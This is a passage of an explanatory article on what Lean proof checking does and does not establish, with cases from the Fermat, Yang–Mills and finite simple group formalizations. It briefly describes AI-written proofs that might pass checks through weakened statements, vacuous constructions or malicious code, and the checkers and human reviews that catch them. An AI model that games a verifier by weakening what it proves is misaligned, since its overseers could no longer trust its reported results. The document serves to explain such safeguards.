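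In lean-eval, the benchmark behind the public leaderboard described earlier, people write the statements to be proved. According to Lean's documentation, contributors put each statement in a file that solvers may not edit, and a problem counts as solved only if a program called comparator accepts the submission. Comparator checks the statement, the axioms and the proof, much as SafeVerify does. It also builds the code in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can do to the rest of the computer. Lean's manual calls comparator the "gold standard" for protection against a deliberately malicious proof.

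The more important difference is that people review the statements. According to Lean's leaderboard page, every new problem will be carefully reviewed. Statements should rely mostly on Mathlib's definitions, "with a page or so of additional setup", and preferably formalize problems that already have a published solution. A reviewer therefore has little new Lean to read, and often has a published solution to compare it with.

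Some lean-eval tasks also require the solver to write a definition. Lwin describes one that asks for a quantifier elimination method and three theorems about it. Quantifier elimination turns a formula containing "for all" or "there exists" into an equivalent one without them. As with the unfinished definitions in a SafeVerify target, the theorems or a human reader must rule out trivial answers.

Lwin's system adds a second AI session that reviews each proof for weakened statements, unsupported assumptions and vacuous constructions. On PutnamBench, 662 of the 672 accepted proofs passed this review in the first round and the other 10 passed in the second. But the reviewer is a language model, so it can make the same kinds of errors as the judges in the previous section.

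### The compiler as final arbiter

Supporters of formal verification argue that it removes the need to rely on one language model to check another's work, since both can make the same mistake. In Lean, an ordinary program checks the proof instead. In its Fermat announcement, Anthropic wrote that proof assistants verify a proof's logic and demonstrate its correctness "beyond a doubt".

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. Lean's manual says the check is meaningful if one believes that the formal statement corresponds to its intended meaning. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research articles that AI has translated into Lean, warns that although the kernel has checked the proofs, the faithfulness of the statements still "require[s] human verification". *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a study of 100 conjectures,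 gives the same caution about its own Lean files. Where possible, it works out its counterexamples by hand so that readers can check them without Lean.

Sometimes the mismatch is easy to see. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Fermat project at Imperial College London, examined the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. Of 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that it did.

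Defenders of formal proof can reply that a reader only has to review the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* says that once the kernel has accepted a proof, nobody needs to read it to know that it establishes its statement. How much this helps depends on how many definitions the statement needs, which varies greatly among three large results from 2026.

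### Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem itself fits in a few:

```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  sorry
```

Even here a translator can make a mistake. Buzzard gives a version that omits the assumptions that a, b and c are positive. It compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Omitting only `hc`, the assumption that c is positive, would be harmless, because c must be positive if a and b are. Anyone who knows Lean and some mathematics can work this out in a few minutes.

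In a 2023 message in the Lean community's chat archive, Jireh Loreaux predicted that mathematicians would quickly accept a formal proof of the theorem because its statement uses simple objects. Loreaux added that it would be "folly" to think formal verification needs no human checking.

People wrote the one-line goal for Anthropic's proof, and comparator confirmed that the theorem matches the statement already in Mathlib, which has human reviewers. The proof uses only the three standard axioms, and nanoda also checked it. We can therefore be about as sure as possible that the theorem implies the intended claim.

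According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no other Lean during the run. This contradicts the account by Jana and colleagues, cited earlier, that mathematicians supplied the statements for Claude to prove. Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, although the project also adapted 106 files from earlier work by people. The agents reviewed one another's statements and caught several false ones. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about.

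Such errors could waste effort but could not make the final theorem false, because nobody can complete a valid proof of a false lemma. True lemmas with misleading names are also harmless, as long as they lead to the final theorem. A reader who only wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem holds can ignore the intermediate theorems, but someone who wants to reuse one needs to check exactly what it states. For example, Anthropic notes that the project proved Mazur's theorem, a deep result about elliptic curves, only in the special cases that the argument needs.

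The size of the project made it harder to establish that Lean had accepted the proof. Agents worked on a platform that checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it cited were true. Two theorems could pass this check by citing each other, even if neither had been proved. The team therefore planned another check that would recompile everything from source, match each proof to its listed statement and look for circular dependencies.

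When Buzzard tried to compile the code, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists similar questions to ask about any claimed proof, including whether the build compiles the file containing the main theorem.

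### Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theories describe the forces between particles, including the strong nuclear force. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4 gravitons, 2026) explains for general readers what this result means. The company gave its Lean proof to an outside committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross.

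The committee focused on the statement being proved. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the formal proof matched the informal one.

On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak", because it did not establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

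An existence theorem says that some object meets a list of conditions. If the list is too short, an unintended object may meet it. The resulting theorem is weaker and does not imply the intended one, so proving it leaves the intended claim open. In this case the proof was valid but the theorem was too weak, so running the kernel again would not have revealed the problem. Experts in the field noticed that a condition was missing and worked out what the theorem should require.

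Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind its construction, and proof checkers do not examine attribution. Based on this episode, they argued for holding such results for a short, fixed period so that the release can explain what the proof does and does not establish. However, the committee will not adopt such a policy until physicists have discussed it. It published the rest of OpenAI's material the same day, marked as unassessed.

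### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. Every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. The original proof of this classification takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

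Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) announced a complete Lean proof of 43.1 million lines, which dozens of AI agents had written in 24 days under the direction of company staff. The work exposed 34 significant problems in the published record that the team had to resolve. The most substantial related to a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe an alternative route around it in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. These problems had remained through decades of human reading, so checking the proof formally was valuable in itself.

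The statement is much harder to check than Fermat's, because it has to define every group on the list. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib. Buzzard says the statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, in a file that imports more than 250,000 lines. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. According to Xena's post, Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

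The proof is about 7,700 times as long as those definitions, so it is still true that statements are easier to review than proofs. Specialists could read 5,600 lines, but two weeks after the announcement Buzzard knew of nobody who had. Other statements pose the same problem. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, not counting any proof.

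Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, though the evidence has limits. The claim that every prime below 10 is 2, 3, 5 or 7 would become false if a translator wrote 8 instead of 7, and no proof of it could pass. Similarly, if the definition of the Monster described some other group, the real Monster would normally be missing from the list of finite simple groups, and the classification would be false.

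But if the translator added 9 to the list of primes, the claim would still be true. Similarly, a proof that every finite simple group is on the list would still be valid if the list included an entry that doesn't belong there, or a family whose definition is too broad. If one family included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial. The size of Axiom's proof and its close connection to the published one make that very unlikely, but they don't rule out smaller errors of the same kind.

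Further theorems could test the definitions. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) constructs eight of the infinite families and 15 of the sporadic groups, though not yet the Monster, and proves that each group is simple and how many elements it has. A proof that Tau Ceti's version of a group is isomorphic to Höhn's (has the same structure) would be good evidence that both definitions are correct.

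People could also write the statement themselves. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives one in an earlier version of Lean, without a proof. It defines most of the sporadic groups by presentations, which list a group's generators and the equations they satisfy. In the Lean community's chat in 2024, Johan Commelin suggested moving this statement to Lean 4 and argued that people should write it by hand even if AI did the proofs. With a human-written Lean 4 statement, a model could try to prove that Axiom's theorem implies it. If Lean accepted that proof, readers would need to review only the human-written statement.

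### From the Lean model to the running program

A Lean theorem about a program is about a Lean definition of that program. In Mistral's bug search, Aeneas produced these definitions by translating Rust programs into Lean. A proof that the Lean version always works applies to the Rust program only if Aeneas translated it correctly and any hand-written models of library functions are accurate. It applies to the machine code that users run only if the Rust compiler also compiled the program correctly. Lean's kernel doesn't check the translation, the models or the compiler.

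Bugs are easier to confirm than correctness, because a developer can run the original program on the input that Leanstral found. If the bug came from a fault in the translation to Lean, the developer wouldn't be able to reproduce it. No single run can confirm a proof that a program works for every input. Developers can run the program and its Lean model on many inputs and compare the results, but agreement on those inputs doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest.

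Programs written directly in Lean need no translation from Rust, but they still go through a compiler. Two keywords also let a programmer make Lean run something other than the code in a definition. `implemented_by` substitutes another Lean function, and `extern` substitutes one from outside Lean, typically written in C. Programmers use both mainly for speed. For example, a sorting function might have a simple definition that is convenient for proofs and a faster version that runs in its place. A theorem about the simple definition doesn't rule out mistakes in the faster version.

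*SafeVerify*'s documentation lists both keywords among the things the program does not check, and suggests searching the source code for them. This makes little difference for a mathematical theorem, because nobody runs a theorem as a program. For software that people will use, Lwin's system is stricter and rejects any submission that contains either keyword.
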